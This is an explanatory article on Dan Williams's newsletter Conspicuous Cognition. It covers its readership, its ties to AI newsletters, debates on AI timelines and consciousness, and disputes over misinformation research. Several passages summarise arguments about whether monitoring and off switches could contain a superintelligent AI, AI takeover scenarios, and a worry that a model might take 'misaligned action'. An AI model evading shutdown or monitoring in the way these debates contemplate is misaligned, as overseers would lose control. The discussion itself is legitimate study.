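# Conspicuous Cognition: its place among newsletters on AI and public knowledge, and how it has been received

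## What Conspicuous Cognition is, who reads it and where it is republished

Conspicuous Cognition is a newsletter and podcast by Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex. He publishes it on Substack, where writers email articles to subscribers and can charge for some of them. His subject is why people believe what they do, especially in politics, and since 2025 he has also spent a good deal of time on artificial intelligence. Writers in this area use the term epistemics for how people and institutions form, check and share beliefs. His two most disputed claims are that commentators blame misinformation and social media for too much of what has gone wrong in democratic politics, and that AI chatbots may pull public opinion back towards experts' views.

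Williams's academic work came before the newsletter. He took his PhD at Cambridge in 2018 and was a research fellow there when the podcast Hear This Idea first interviewed him in 2020, for *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. He was then studying how irrationality and bias can be socially adaptive, meaning useful to the person who has them even if the resulting belief is false. By his second interview, *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, he was a lecturer at Sussex and an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and was still working on much the same question. He told the host that people reason fairly well when they need the truth, but that a lot of reasoning serves to persuade others or protect the reasoner's reputation, and a biased argument works well for those purposes.

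Williams's discussion of evangelism illustrates his approach. A popular theory holds that some ideas spread like viruses, so a religion that tells believers to spread it will spread. Williams objects that Christian doctrine tells over two billion Christians to evangelise, yet hardly any do, while followers of other belief systems put great effort into winning converts without being told to. He thinks people spread their group's beliefs because other members reward them for it with status and trust. In autumn 2025 he was finishing a co-authored book along these lines, *The Social Roots of Delusions*, according to his *Evolutionary Psychology, Politics, and the Humanities*.

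The newsletter's title adapts "conspicuous consumption", the economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen's phrase for spending that displays the spender's status. Williams applies the idea to beliefs. He writes in *Fashionable Ideas* that most beliefs, such as the belief that there is milk in the fridge, help people get about and have to be roughly accurate, but that people hold others because of the impression they make. Veblen described a society with one status hierarchy, whereas Williams sees many, each with its own fashions, among right-wing populists and online conspiracy theorists as much as among graduates of elite universities. He also notes that the analogy with luxury goods is imperfect, because poverty stops people from buying a Rolex but doesn't limit which political opinions they can hold.

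Williams began posting regularly on 1 January 2024, with an essay a week. Reletter's *Conspicuous Cognition*, a page in a commercial newsletter directory, counted 138 issues by late November 2026, about 152 weeks later, so he has nearly kept that pace. Some essays and the full archive are for paying subscribers only. The podcast started in September 2025 as "AI Sessions", with Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of mind and AI ethicist, as co-host. The first episode was about whether AI is an ordinary technology or closer to a superintelligent alien species (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks). Later episodes usually have a guest. Guests in spring 2026 included the astronomer David Kipping and Robert Long, who studies the possible welfare of AI systems. The episodes Williams posted in *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* that May were about eighty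 minutes each, with transcripts lightly edited by AI.

### Subscribers and views

The best readership figures come from Williams himself. In his review of the year, Conspicuous Cognition's *2025* (2026), he reported roughly 19,800 subscribers as of 5 January 2026 and an average of about 120,000 views a month, with a lot of variation between months. He did not divide the subscribers, who are the people on the mailing list, into free and paid. Each opening of a post counts as a view, so one reader can account for dozens. The average is about six views per subscriber per month, though some views must come from people who followed a link and never signed up.

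Sidestack, another directory, still listed a lower figure in June 2026, with more than 9,000 free and more than 100 paid subscribers, at $8 a month or $80 a year. Sidestack had probably not updated the entry for a long time, since a directory that rounds down to the nearest thousand would not print "9K+" for a list of 19,800. According to Reletter, the newsletter ranked 63rd on Substack's chart of free science newsletters and 38th on the paid chart in late November 2026. The higher paid ranking may mean that an unusually large share of readers pay, or just that fewer newsletters compete on that chart.

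Are these large numbers? Four other newsletters make a natural comparison for his writing on AI:

- **Astral Codex Ten** is Scott Alexander's blog on reasoning, science and AI. Its tagline, which appears in the list of recommendations that Collins keeps in *Jason Collins blog*, is Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) and the words "all the rest is commentary".
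- **Marcus on AI** is by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
- **Understanding AI** is by Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who explains how the technology works and what it is doing to the economy.
- **AI as Normal Technology** is by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. It was AI Snake Oil until September 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, renamed it after their best-known essay. They hold that AI will spread, and that societies will control it, much as happened with electricity and the internet.

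The last of these offers a rough sense of scale. When Narayanan appeared on the podcast Poets & Thinkers, before the change of name, the host credited AI Snake Oil with more than 60,000 readers, about three times Williams's list. The comparison is loose, because the figure comes from a host's introduction and "readers" may not mean subscribers, but the gap is large enough that AI Snake Oil probably did have the bigger audience. Narayanan also has a platform well beyond Substack. In October 2026 he was the guest on *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, and the programme notes called his essay with Kapoor "extremely influential".

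### What likes and comments can show

Substack home pages show two numbers beside each post, which in the platform's usual layout count likes and comments. On the home page of Williams's *Conspicuous Cognition* (2025) on 26 September 2025, a July essay on social media had 141 and 94, while the first AI Sessions episode had 17 and 1. Some of the neighbouring posts make it harder to conclude from this gap that Williams's readers cared about social media and not about AI.

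| Post | Published | Days online | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sessions #1 (podcast episode) | 18 September | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Against Bluesky (and Blueskyism) | 14 September | 12 | 130 | 51 |
| Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence: syllabus and readings | 7 September | 19 | 98 | 25 |
| Will AI Change Everything? (with Shevlin) | 19 August | 38 | 48 | 8 |
| The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think | 26 July | 62 | 141 | 94 |

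Age may explain some of the difference, since the July essay had had 62 days to collect likes and the episode eight. But the Bluesky essay was only four days older than the episode and had more than seven times as many likes. Subject doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since even a reading list on the philosophy of AI reached 98 likes. The remaining explanation is format. A 77-minute recording is a bigger commitment than an essay, and people who listen in a podcast app never see Substack's like button, so the episode's audience was probably larger than its 17 likes suggest.

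In November 2026, podcast episodes also drew far fewer likes than an essay, even though they had been out longer. Reletter showed an essay on AI, "The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct", with 183 likes after six days. The episode with Narayanan had 39 after twelve days, and one with Séb Krier, who used to lead work on frontier AI policy at Google DeepMind, had 27 after twenty-five. The podcast also has listeners on Apple's service, where in June 2026 it reached 71st place among philosophy podcasts in Canada and in Germany, and 85th in Great Britain, according to My Podcast Data's *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast*. However, chart places don't show how many people listen, and philosophy is a small category.

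Comparing likes between newsletters is even riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor's post announcing their new name has 219 likes and 29 comments, fewer comments than the Bluesky essay drew from a much smaller subscriber list. The number of comments seems to depend at least as much on how much readers find to dispute as on the size of the audience.

### How the work reaches other people's readers

The simplest way for Substack writers to send readers to one another is to recommend other newsletters, which Substack lists on a page with a subscribe button next to each. Williams recommended 36 in September 2025. The home page displayed five of them, by Will Storr, Maarten Boudry, Jimmy Alfonso Licon, Rob Henderson and the pseudonymous Koenfucius. Sidestack's entry also lists Boudry and Koenfucius, along with Thom Scott-Phillips, Musa al-Gharbi and the philosopher Joseph Heath. Most of these people write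 about human behaviour, status or politics, and several appear in Williams's essays. Storr and al-Gharbi are among the sources for "Status, Class, and the Crisis of Expertise", his most-read essay of 2025. A recommendation is no sign of agreement, since Williams spent much of "Fashionable Ideas" criticising the notion of "luxury beliefs", which Henderson invented. Williams has adopted Heath's term "highbrow misinformation" for misleading claims that circulate among educated people and respected institutions. The journalist Matt Yglesias calls the same thing "elite misinformation".

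A cross-post goes further than a recommendation, since one newsletter republishes or adapts an article from another. The Substack Talking Big Ideas ran "Fashionable Ideas" as a guest column. Its editor, who had never met Williams and had found him on the platform, likened him to Christopher Hitchens and urged readers to subscribe to Conspicuous Cognition. Williams also publishes guest posts, including one in August 2025 by a writer who signs as Paul S., which argued against much of current political philosophy. The magazines Persuasion and Asterisk have published essays by Williams on misinformation and social media.

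Other people's podcasts have probably introduced Williams to more strangers than any of this, though there are no figures to confirm it. Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who hosts The Good Fight, said in *Dan Williams on Misinformation* that he may have first noticed Williams through an article on that subject. Much of the later argument depends on how misinformation, meaning false or misleading content, is defined. A narrow definition covers only clear falsehoods, such as the invented news story that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. A broad one also includes true facts presented misleadingly. Williams's example for Mounk was an accurate report of vaccine-related deaths that leaves readers thinking vaccines are far more dangerous than they are. Mounk later had him back for a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, and Williams has also been on a podcast about evolutionary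 psychology hosted by David Pietraszewski and David Pinsof.

Reletter lists Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Hear This Idea, among the contributors to Conspicuous Cognition. It also lists Robert Wright, author of *The Moral Animal*, and Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Other publications have shared or reported on individual essays. Dense Discovery's *Issue 348* (2025) led with Williams's essay on status and expertise, and the blog Roughly Daily quoted it at length. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported on his essay connecting chatbots with Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who proposed a century ago that official "intelligence bureaus" should assemble facts for citizens and policymakers. That essay is part of a broader contrast Williams draws between social media, a "democratising" technology that shifts influence over opinion from experts and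 gatekeepers to the general public, and LLMs, a "technocratising" technology that shifts it back towards experts.

Philosophers read Williams as a colleague. *How it Started vs. How it's Going*, written on Open Questions by someone who teaches philosophy, counts him among the "veterans" of philosophy on Substack. The most specific endorsement comes from the writer Andy Masley (2025), who wrote in *A quick plug for my recent podcast appearance* that Williams fills "a pretty vital niche" because he criticises elite narratives about misinformation and democracy while still deferring to scientific and economic authorities. Masley had just been the podcast's first guest and is friendly to Williams, as is nearly everyone in this account. All of them also have a newsletter, blog or podcast of their own, so the other nineteen thousand subscribers may be quite different.

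Conspicuous Cognition has only weak ties to the four AI newsletters. None of them is among the eight recommendations named above, although the rest of the 36 could include one, and Williams has no known cross-posts with any of the four. The strongest link is the November 2026 episode with Narayanan, whom Substack credits as a co-author. The only known link to Alexander is a comment at Astral Codex Ten, in which a reader reported seeing Williams "restack" one of Alexander's posts (share it with his own followers) and say that it had cleared his mind. No comparable link to Marcus or Lee is known.

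## How its view of AI compares with those of other newsletters

Williams has worked out most of his views on AI's future in conversation with Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre. The notes to Conspicuous Cognition's *AI Sessions #1* (September 2025) contrast the view that AI is a normal technology with the view that companies may be on the way to building autonomous agents that could wipe out the human species. The reading list covers both views, including Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Scott Alexander in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

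In later episodes, neither host's view fully matches either picture. In January 2026 they discussed how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual work a person can. Williams published cautious takeaways on behalf of both: people don't agree on what AGI means, human intelligence is an imperfect model for it, and AI could transform the economy without ever meeting the definition. They expected incremental progress, not a sudden breakthrough.

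By March, both Williams and Shevlin expected powerful AI sooner than they had before. Shevlin told Williams that he had spent most of 2025 pushing his forecasts back because AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were so bad. He had expected good ones to take two or three years, but they arrived within a few months. Williams had given an agent a chaotic folder of notes and drafts for a book, with a prompt of four or five sentences. Within twenty minutes it had organised the folder and summarised the book's weaknesses. This is an anecdote, and Williams acknowledged that what impresses users may not be what changes the world.

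Williams's bigger change of mind concerns a view he held when he finished his PhD in 2018. His thesis was on the idea that the brain works by predicting its inputs, and it drew on the generative AI of the time. He was convinced that prediction could explain perception and movement but not language and higher thought, and that intelligent machines were decades away. He now calls this a "catastrophic error" and says that Gary Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker had influenced him. He moved to studying belief and misinformation, the newsletter's main subject, partly because he expected AI to progress slowly.

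In May 2026 Williams told the astronomer David Kipping that he was "extremely uncertain" about AI timelines and had some doubts that the current design of LLMs would lead to AGI. In an episode with Alexander Kustov, a social scientist, he said there was "definitely a chance" that by 2030 AI could replace everything people do cognitively. The two statements are compatible, but he put no number on the chance, so it's hard to tell how likely he thinks this is.

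Shevlin goes further. He told Williams in March that he found it very hard to see how most white-collar jobs would survive the next two or three years. In May he said that unless developers align AI systems with human interests, there's "a good chance they might kill everyone". Williams is "not that sympathetic" to such talk among the rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk, though he thinks they at least understand the technology. He worries more about who will control AI. When the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of Claude, he had no sympathy for the Trump administration, but he asked whether a few unrepresentative people at private firms should have so much power.

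### Could a chatbot be conscious?

The hosts' positions are reversed on consciousness. In the May 2026 episode, Williams put the probability that a leading AI model is conscious at 20%, while Shevlin said 5–10%. Williams is a computational functionalist, meaning he thinks the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness on any hardware. He bases most of his 20% on how little anyone knows about consciousness, and raises it slightly because of the systems' intelligence.

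Shevlin's lower figure is surprising, because he had just published an essay, "Behaviourism's Revenge", that supports the other side. In it he predicts that people will come to treat AI as conscious because of how it talks, and that scientists won't be able to correct them because they have no agreed theory of consciousness. He also takes seriously the idea that behaving like a conscious being is enough to be one. He told Williams that if scientists announced that consciousness was a certain brain property, and then found that one person in a thousand lacked it but behaved normally, most of us would think the theory was wrong, not that these people felt nothing.

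One objection is that companies design chatbots to seem human. Shevlin compares this to designing a stage set. A painted forest fools nobody, so the designer adds potted trees, then more trees, then soil, and eventually there is a forest on the stage. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini object that the Earth would still be round even if everyone came to believe it was flat. Shevlin replies that we have a good theory of the Earth but no good theory of consciousness. This explains why experts can't overrule the public, but it gives no reason to think the public is right. Shevlin himself is torn, and finds it hard to believe that whether a lobster feels pain in boiling water depends on how anyone interprets the lobster.

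There's little sign that he has changed his mind about today's systems. In October 2025 he told Williams there was a "non-trivial chance" that some of them had a minimal form of consciousness, and 5–10% is a fair reading of that phrase.

They also disagree about whether it would be wrong to build AI that loves being a servant. Williams is inclined to think it would be fine, since training creates the AI's desires rather than overriding existing ones. Shevlin thinks it would keep the AI from flourishing in most of the ways a mind can. He allows an exception for safety, and imagines plague survivors in a sealed bunker who will all die if their vaccinated children ever open the door. He says the survivors may brainwash the children into wanting to stay, but only while they look for a way to let everyone out safely.

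### Normal or profoundly abnormal?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to restructure. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the whole building. Safety rules slow adoption further in medicine and other risky fields, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

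They don't think greater intelligence would let an AI take over, because people's power comes mainly from their tools and institutions, and AI will add to those tools. A system that badly misread its instructions would probably fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. Companies can also limit what an AI system can access, monitor it and shut it down, much as they do with other dangerous machinery.

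Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb harm from any source. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They object that this is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on three companies' models, one security flaw can affect them all.

Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replied that summer with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that AI is already spreading faster than the electricity comparison predicts, since a doctor or programmer can start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer to redesign anything. They also don't accept that there's a firm limit on how quickly AI could improve itself. AI research happens largely on computers inside AI companies, so the models could improve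 quickly even if hospitals and regulators stayed as slow as ever. Finally, they doubt that monitoring and off switches would contain a system much cleverer than the people operating them.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Later in 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and some of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They disagree largely about how soon such a system could arrive. Alexander's side thinks it could happen within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is very unlikely.

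### Marcus and Lee

Marcus doubts the technology itself. He thinks LLMs learn statistical patterns and don't reliably apply abstract rules, so they fail on problems that differ too much from their training data. In June 2025 he drew on *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers that tested "reasoning" models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. One simple procedure solves it for any number of discs, but the models' accuracy collapsed as the stack grew. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move, and that the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disc. The same models could easily write a short program that solved the puzzle. Marcus thinks this supports his view, because a program is the kind of explicit, rule-based machinery he has long wanted developers to combine with neural networks.

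He expects AI to change society more slowly than the companies promise. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) he argued that unreliable AI could do great damage if companies deployed it widely, whether or not superintelligence was near. He therefore wants strong regulation now, and favors much more government intervention than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

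Timothy B. Lee is less sceptical about the technology. He regards LLMs as useful and improving, with specific engineering problems that may hold them back. One, which he explained in late 2025, is "context rot", a model's tendency to perform worse as it has to keep track of more text. This matters for long jobs, where a human employee would gradually learn what is relevant. His view of social change is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He has followed the driverless taxi company Waymo for years and read its crash reports, and its cars had a good safety record long before most cities had any of them.

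Lee also doubts that AI will take over the world. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he found the case for doom unconvincing. He thinks its supporters overrate what intelligence alone can achieve in a physical world where people run the factories and power stations. That argument could weaken if robots came to do this work.

### How the positions have held up

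These statements by Marcus and Lee are a year or more old, and Marcus's has held up less well on what AI can do. Shevlin told Williams and Kipping in May 2026 that AI had played a central part in solving several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A few years earlier, Shevlin had shared some of the doubts about what systems built to predict text could do. It's hard to see how these systems could solve such problems without reasoning in some useful sense.

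Marcus's complaint about reliability held up better, at least that spring. Kipping told Williams that almost every time he used a model for research, its first attempt contained a mistake, which he caught with a rough calculation. A colleague's student had asked ChatGPT to revise a whole paper, and it returned one twice as long, with the figures ruined. These are one astronomer's accounts, and newer models may well do better.

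Alexander's argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, so progress in programming matters most for his case. Agents arrived years before Shevlin expected them, which supports Alexander's argument. So does Kipping's view that AI already had something close to "coding supremacy", though Kipping didn't think in May that it could do science on its own. Programming is a large part of AI research, but the work also requires choosing worthwhile experiments and noticing when a result is wrong.

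On AI's social effects, though, the anecdotes favour Narayanan and Kapoor. In March Williams said that friends and relatives described parts of their jobs that he was certain AI could already do, and were amazed to hear it. Kipping had noticed that some left-leaning students refused to use AI at all. People were using AI for less than it could do, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though a few stories can't show how wide the gap is. The stories also don't refute Alexander, who expects dramatic changes after AI has automated research, or Shevlin, whose forecast about white-collar jobs has until 2028 or 2029 to come true.

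There is less evidence on control. In April 2026 Williams and Shevlin talked to Robert Long about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet released to the public. A company can evidently still hold back a powerful model, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that ordinary precautions will do much to keep AI under control. But Anthropic's own document on the model, which Williams also quoted, includes a worry that nobody had about electricity, that distress in the model might cause "misaligned action", meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend.

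### Different methods, few exchanges

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Alexander and his co-authors make forecasts with dates that can turn out wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of earlier technologies, which is a good guide only if AI resembles them, and Alexander disputes that it does. Marcus looks for tasks that models fail. He finds real weaknesses this way, but his examples can be out of date within months, when a new model passes the test. Lee reports on particular products and companies, which keeps him close to the facts but can't settle much about systems that nobody has built.

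Williams comes from philosophy and social psychology, and he often asks why people hold the views they do about AI. In the March episode he complained that critics make every available charge against the technology, from water use to unemployment, however weak some of them are. Shevlin has suggested that dislike of technology companies leads people to underrate what AI can do. Both may be right about many critics, but a bad motive for a belief doesn't make it false. This approach also produces fewer testable claims than forecasting does. Williams's clearest number is his 20% estimate for AI consciousness, which nobody knows how to check.

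Williams has had little direct debate with the other writers, except Narayanan, who was his podcast guest in November 2026. Williams calls Alexander his favourite blogger, and the first AI Sessions episode used Alexander's work, but Alexander is not known to have published a reply to Williams on AI. Marcus influenced Williams's early forecasts, which Williams has since publicly said were wrong. Williams has had no known exchange with Marcus or Lee.

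## The disputes over misinformation and social media

Williams has argued with more people about misinformation than about AI, including some who study it professionally. The subject was already in the news when he started the newsletter. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) published a report in which nearly 1,500 experts, policymakers and industry leaders ranked false information as the biggest global risk over the next two years, above extreme weather and societal polarisation. The next year's respondents also ranked it first, according to *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

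Williams criticised the ranking sharply that month. The election forecaster Nate Silver helped to publicise his criticism with a post on 11 January, which praised an essay on how misinformation "is not really a coherent concept". That essay was probably a piece Williams had just written about the concept itself, rather than the one about the ranking. *Experts declare misinformation greatest threat in the world* (2024), published on the conservative American site Hot Air, quoted Silver's post and ended by advising readers to avoid experts altogether, which is nearly the opposite of what Williams thinks.

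### Why Williams thinks the ranking was wrong

His argument starts from how little outright fake news most people see. In Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022), he said that in countries like the United States it makes up a "pretty negligible" share of most people's information. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 study that put fake news at 0.15% of Americans' media diet. News of all kinds made up at most about 14% of that diet, so fake news was roughly 1% of the news. But the researchers identified fake news by its publisher, so a politician's lie on a major television channel didn't count.

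Williams also thinks that false stories rarely change minds, because the people who seek them out mostly hold conspiratorial views already. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, his essay for Asterisk, he cites an experiment with 39,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, in which researchers removed political adverts from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Adverts differ from fake news, but if professional campaigners with large budgets can barely shift opinion, a made-up story on an obscure website probably does no better.

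Williams argues that so much misinformation circulates because there is demand for it. People often want to believe that their side is right, but they can't believe things at will, and they need reasons that will stand up in front of other people. In *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (2022), Williams describes a market in which pundits and media outlets compete to supply those reasons. If a platform bans one supplier, the demand remains and another supplier can meet it. So he calls misinformation a symptom in *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease*, and doubts that debunking or censorship will do much about the causes.

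### How much depends on the definition

These arguments work best for clear fabrications. Williams accepts that misinformation is common and influential if the term also covers true but misleading content. But he objects that such content isn't new, and that no expert can identify it neutrally, because experts' values and beliefs partly determine what context they think a true report should have included. The World Economic Forum's ranking therefore looks wrong on the narrow definition and close to trivial on the broad one, since mistaken beliefs play some part in almost every war and financial crisis.

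Others have run into the same difficulty. The Pulitzer Center reports that a committee chaired by the Harvard researcher Kasisomayajula Viswanath first tried defining scientific misinformation as information that contradicts the scientific consensus. Its members then had to ask when a consensus exists and when scientists may legitimately dissent from it. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, urges researchers to state exactly which kind of content they studied and how far their findings apply to other kinds.

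Scott Alexander made a similar argument a year before Williams started the newsletter. In "The Media Very Rarely Lies" (December 2022), he argued that even Infowars, the conspiracy site run by Alex Jones, seldom invents facts. One of its stories reported alarming numbers of miscarriages and stillbirths after COVID vaccination. The numbers came from a real US government database, but anyone can submit a report to it, and a report doesn't show that a vaccine caused anything. Alexander concluded that censors can't just remove lies, since they would have to judge which context matters, and respectable newspapers leave out context too. Williams uses much the same observation to argue against the idea of a science of misinformation, but puts more weight than Alexander does on what audiences want to hear.

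A 2024 study of vaccine content on Facebook, by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand in *Science*, shows how much the definition of misinformation matters. They tested headlines on 18,725 people and used the results to estimate how 13,206 links had affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines, including accurate reports of rare deaths, had an estimated 46 times as much effect overall. This supports Williams if misinformation is defined narrowly. But content that is misleading in the broader sense may have prevented many vaccinations, which makes it hard to call the whole subject a panic.

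### The misinformation researchers' reply

The Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden has been Williams's most persistent opponent. The host of Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) asked him the title question, and he answered "Absolutely not." In *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health* (2024), Lewandowsky, van der Linden and Norman defended the World Economic Forum's ranking within weeks of its publication. They noted that more than four billion people would be voting that year, and called it "disingenuous" to dismiss the ranking as an excuse for censorship. That October, van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky argued in *Misinformation is a threat to society* (2024) that misinformation has clear and measurable effects, and that people who play these down endanger fact-based public debate.

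This side often cites a 2021 experiment on COVID vaccines by Sahil Loomba and colleagues. They showed recent misinformation about the vaccines to 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States, and factual information to another 1,000 in each country. Compared with the factual information, the misinformation reduced the share who would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, it's reasonable to say the misinformation caused the drop. But everyone in the experiment had to look at it, whereas most people outside a laboratory would never have sought it out. The researchers also measured what people intended straight afterwards, not whether they later got vaccinated.

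Ecker, Tay and colleagues give the fullest defence of the field in their literature review, *Why misinformation must not be ignored*. They conclude that misinformation is a "nontrivial part of the information environment" and can harm people's beliefs, decisions and behaviour. Altay and Mercier (2026) replied in *Misinformation is a symptom* with an argument very similar to that of Williams, who relies heavily on Mercier's work. They accept that misinformation shapes the particular false belief a person adopts, such as that vaccines cause autism, but not that it explains why the person refuses the vaccine. In their view, mistrust or polarisation explains both the belief and the refusal.

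This reply may separate distrust from misinformation too sharply. Suppose a father doesn't vaccinate his daughter because he distrusts doctors and has heard that vaccines cause autism. If he would have vaccinated her had either factor been absent, both were causes. The dispute depends on how many people are like him, and researchers don't have a good estimate. The American Psychological Association (2024) wrote that there is consensus that misinformation plays a role in many well-known cases, but also that scholars had noted the lack of direct causal evidence. In October 2025, the association published a consensus statement on health misinformation, with van der Linden as first author.

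Two studies from 2026 partly support each side. *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026) reports an experiment in which 203 adults rated mock social media posts. They found false posts less credible than true ones and were less inclined to like or comment on them, but no less inclined to share them. *Moral anger overrides credibility and accelerates the spread of misinformation online* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who feel moral anger become readier to share false information and pay less attention to whether the source is credible. Williams could fairly answer that sharing a story doesn't mean believing it, but a falsehood that people share because it makes them angry can still reach someone who believes it.

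### *Foolproof* and the idea of a vaccine

Williams and van der Linden also disagree about how to respond to misinformation. In his book *Foolproof*, which Williams reviewed for Boston Review, van der Linden compares misinformation to a virus. His remedy is "inoculation", in which people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, with an explanation of how it works, and should then recognise the technique elsewhere. The techniques include emotional language, conspiracy theories and attempts to discredit opponents.

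Williams objects that these aren't reliable signs of falsehood. A truthful account of a massacre will probably be emotional, some conspiracies are real, and some people deserve to be discredited. Training might therefore make people more suspicious of everything but no better at telling true from false. He also rejects the comparison with a virus, because people choose much of what they read and believe. *Misinformation on Misinformation*, a 2023 paper by Sacha Altay and two colleagues, also objects to treating audiences as passive. The Marxist site Red Sails republished the paper, so this kind of criticism appeals to some readers on the left as well as to readers of Hot Air.

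Inoculation has had some success on a large scale. The University of Bristol's *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here's how we can fight back* describes a campaign that showed short educational videos to 38 million people in Eastern Europe and frequently improved their ability to recognise misleading rhetoric about Ukrainian refugees. This was the campaign's aim, but the result does not show whether viewers went on to form more accurate beliefs about refugees, which Williams doubts.

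Some readers have taken a more individual lesson from Williams than he intends. The Irish Times column *Awareness of your own biases is the best defence against misinformation* (2025) recommends him as a guide to the problem. Williams does think people should be humbler about their own biases, but he told Mounk that the main task is to rebuild trust in institutions. Researchers in the field have also continued to listen to him, and in May 2026 he gave a talk titled *The Focus on Misinformation in Science and Society* in the Network Science Institute's series on misinformation.

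### Highbrow misinformation

In *On Highbrow Misinformation*, Williams argued that if true but misleading content counts as misinformation, then universities, governments and serious newspapers also produce some. The argument reached a wider readership in Persuasion as *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*. Williams prefers "highbrow", which Heath had used in the phrase "highbrow climate misinformation", to Yglesias's "elite". Donald Trump and Elon Musk are plainly members of an elite, but nobody who complains about elite misinformation means their falsehoods.

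Accurate figures about climate change can mislead people. Williams lists several common beliefs that he thinks mainstream reporting has encouraged, including that climate change will leave the world poorer than it is today. Economists who forecast losses usually compare a warmer future with a hypothetical, richer one without the warming, so people can lose 10% and still be much better off than now. Another of these beliefs is that a handful of companies produce most carbon emissions. The figures behind this claim count the carbon that customers release when they burn the companies' fuel.

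His other cases are British or partly British. The gender pay gap compares average earnings, but many people think it compares men and women in the same job. Williams had assumed that good evidence supported medical treatments for young people who want to change gender, until the Cass Review in England found that much of that evidence was weak. He had also dismissed claims that men of Pakistani heritage were over-represented in gangs that sexually exploited children, partly because a 2020 Home Office report said that offenders' ethnicity was in line with the general population. Baroness Casey later found that the data couldn't support the report's claim, since nobody had recorded the ethnicity of two-thirds of perpetrators. In three areas with better records, Asian men were over-represented among suspects.

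Williams doesn't think anyone needs to plan this. Academics, journalists and officials have become more alike in their politics, as graduates have moved towards progressive views on culture and other voters have moved away from those views. People who all lean the same way tend to miss the same mistakes, which a group with more varied biases can catch. He told Mounk that people are often punished more for pointing out elite misinformation than for spreading it.

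Williams criticises the broad definition of misinformation but also uses it. He told Mounk that journalists and ordinary citizens may use the word as loosely as they like, but he objects when researchers present a loose definition as the basis for objective findings, or when governments use one to decide what to restrict.

Williams's claims about influence are harder to reconcile. He cites a 2023 survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 16 to 25 agreed that climate change had doomed humanity, and he blames mainstream reporting. Elsewhere he argues that the media rarely change people's minds. These claims are partly compatible, because he accepts that people learn from sources they trust, and few teenagers have fixed views on climate forecasts. But many Republicans trust Trump, and Williams himself writes that a campaign by Trump and other party leaders supported the belief that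 the 2020 election was stolen. If respectable newspapers can mislead their audience, it's hard to see why Trump can't. An essay in Scientific American argues for a wider definition of misinformation partly for this reason, since removing every fake news link from Facebook would have done nothing about Trump's televised lies.

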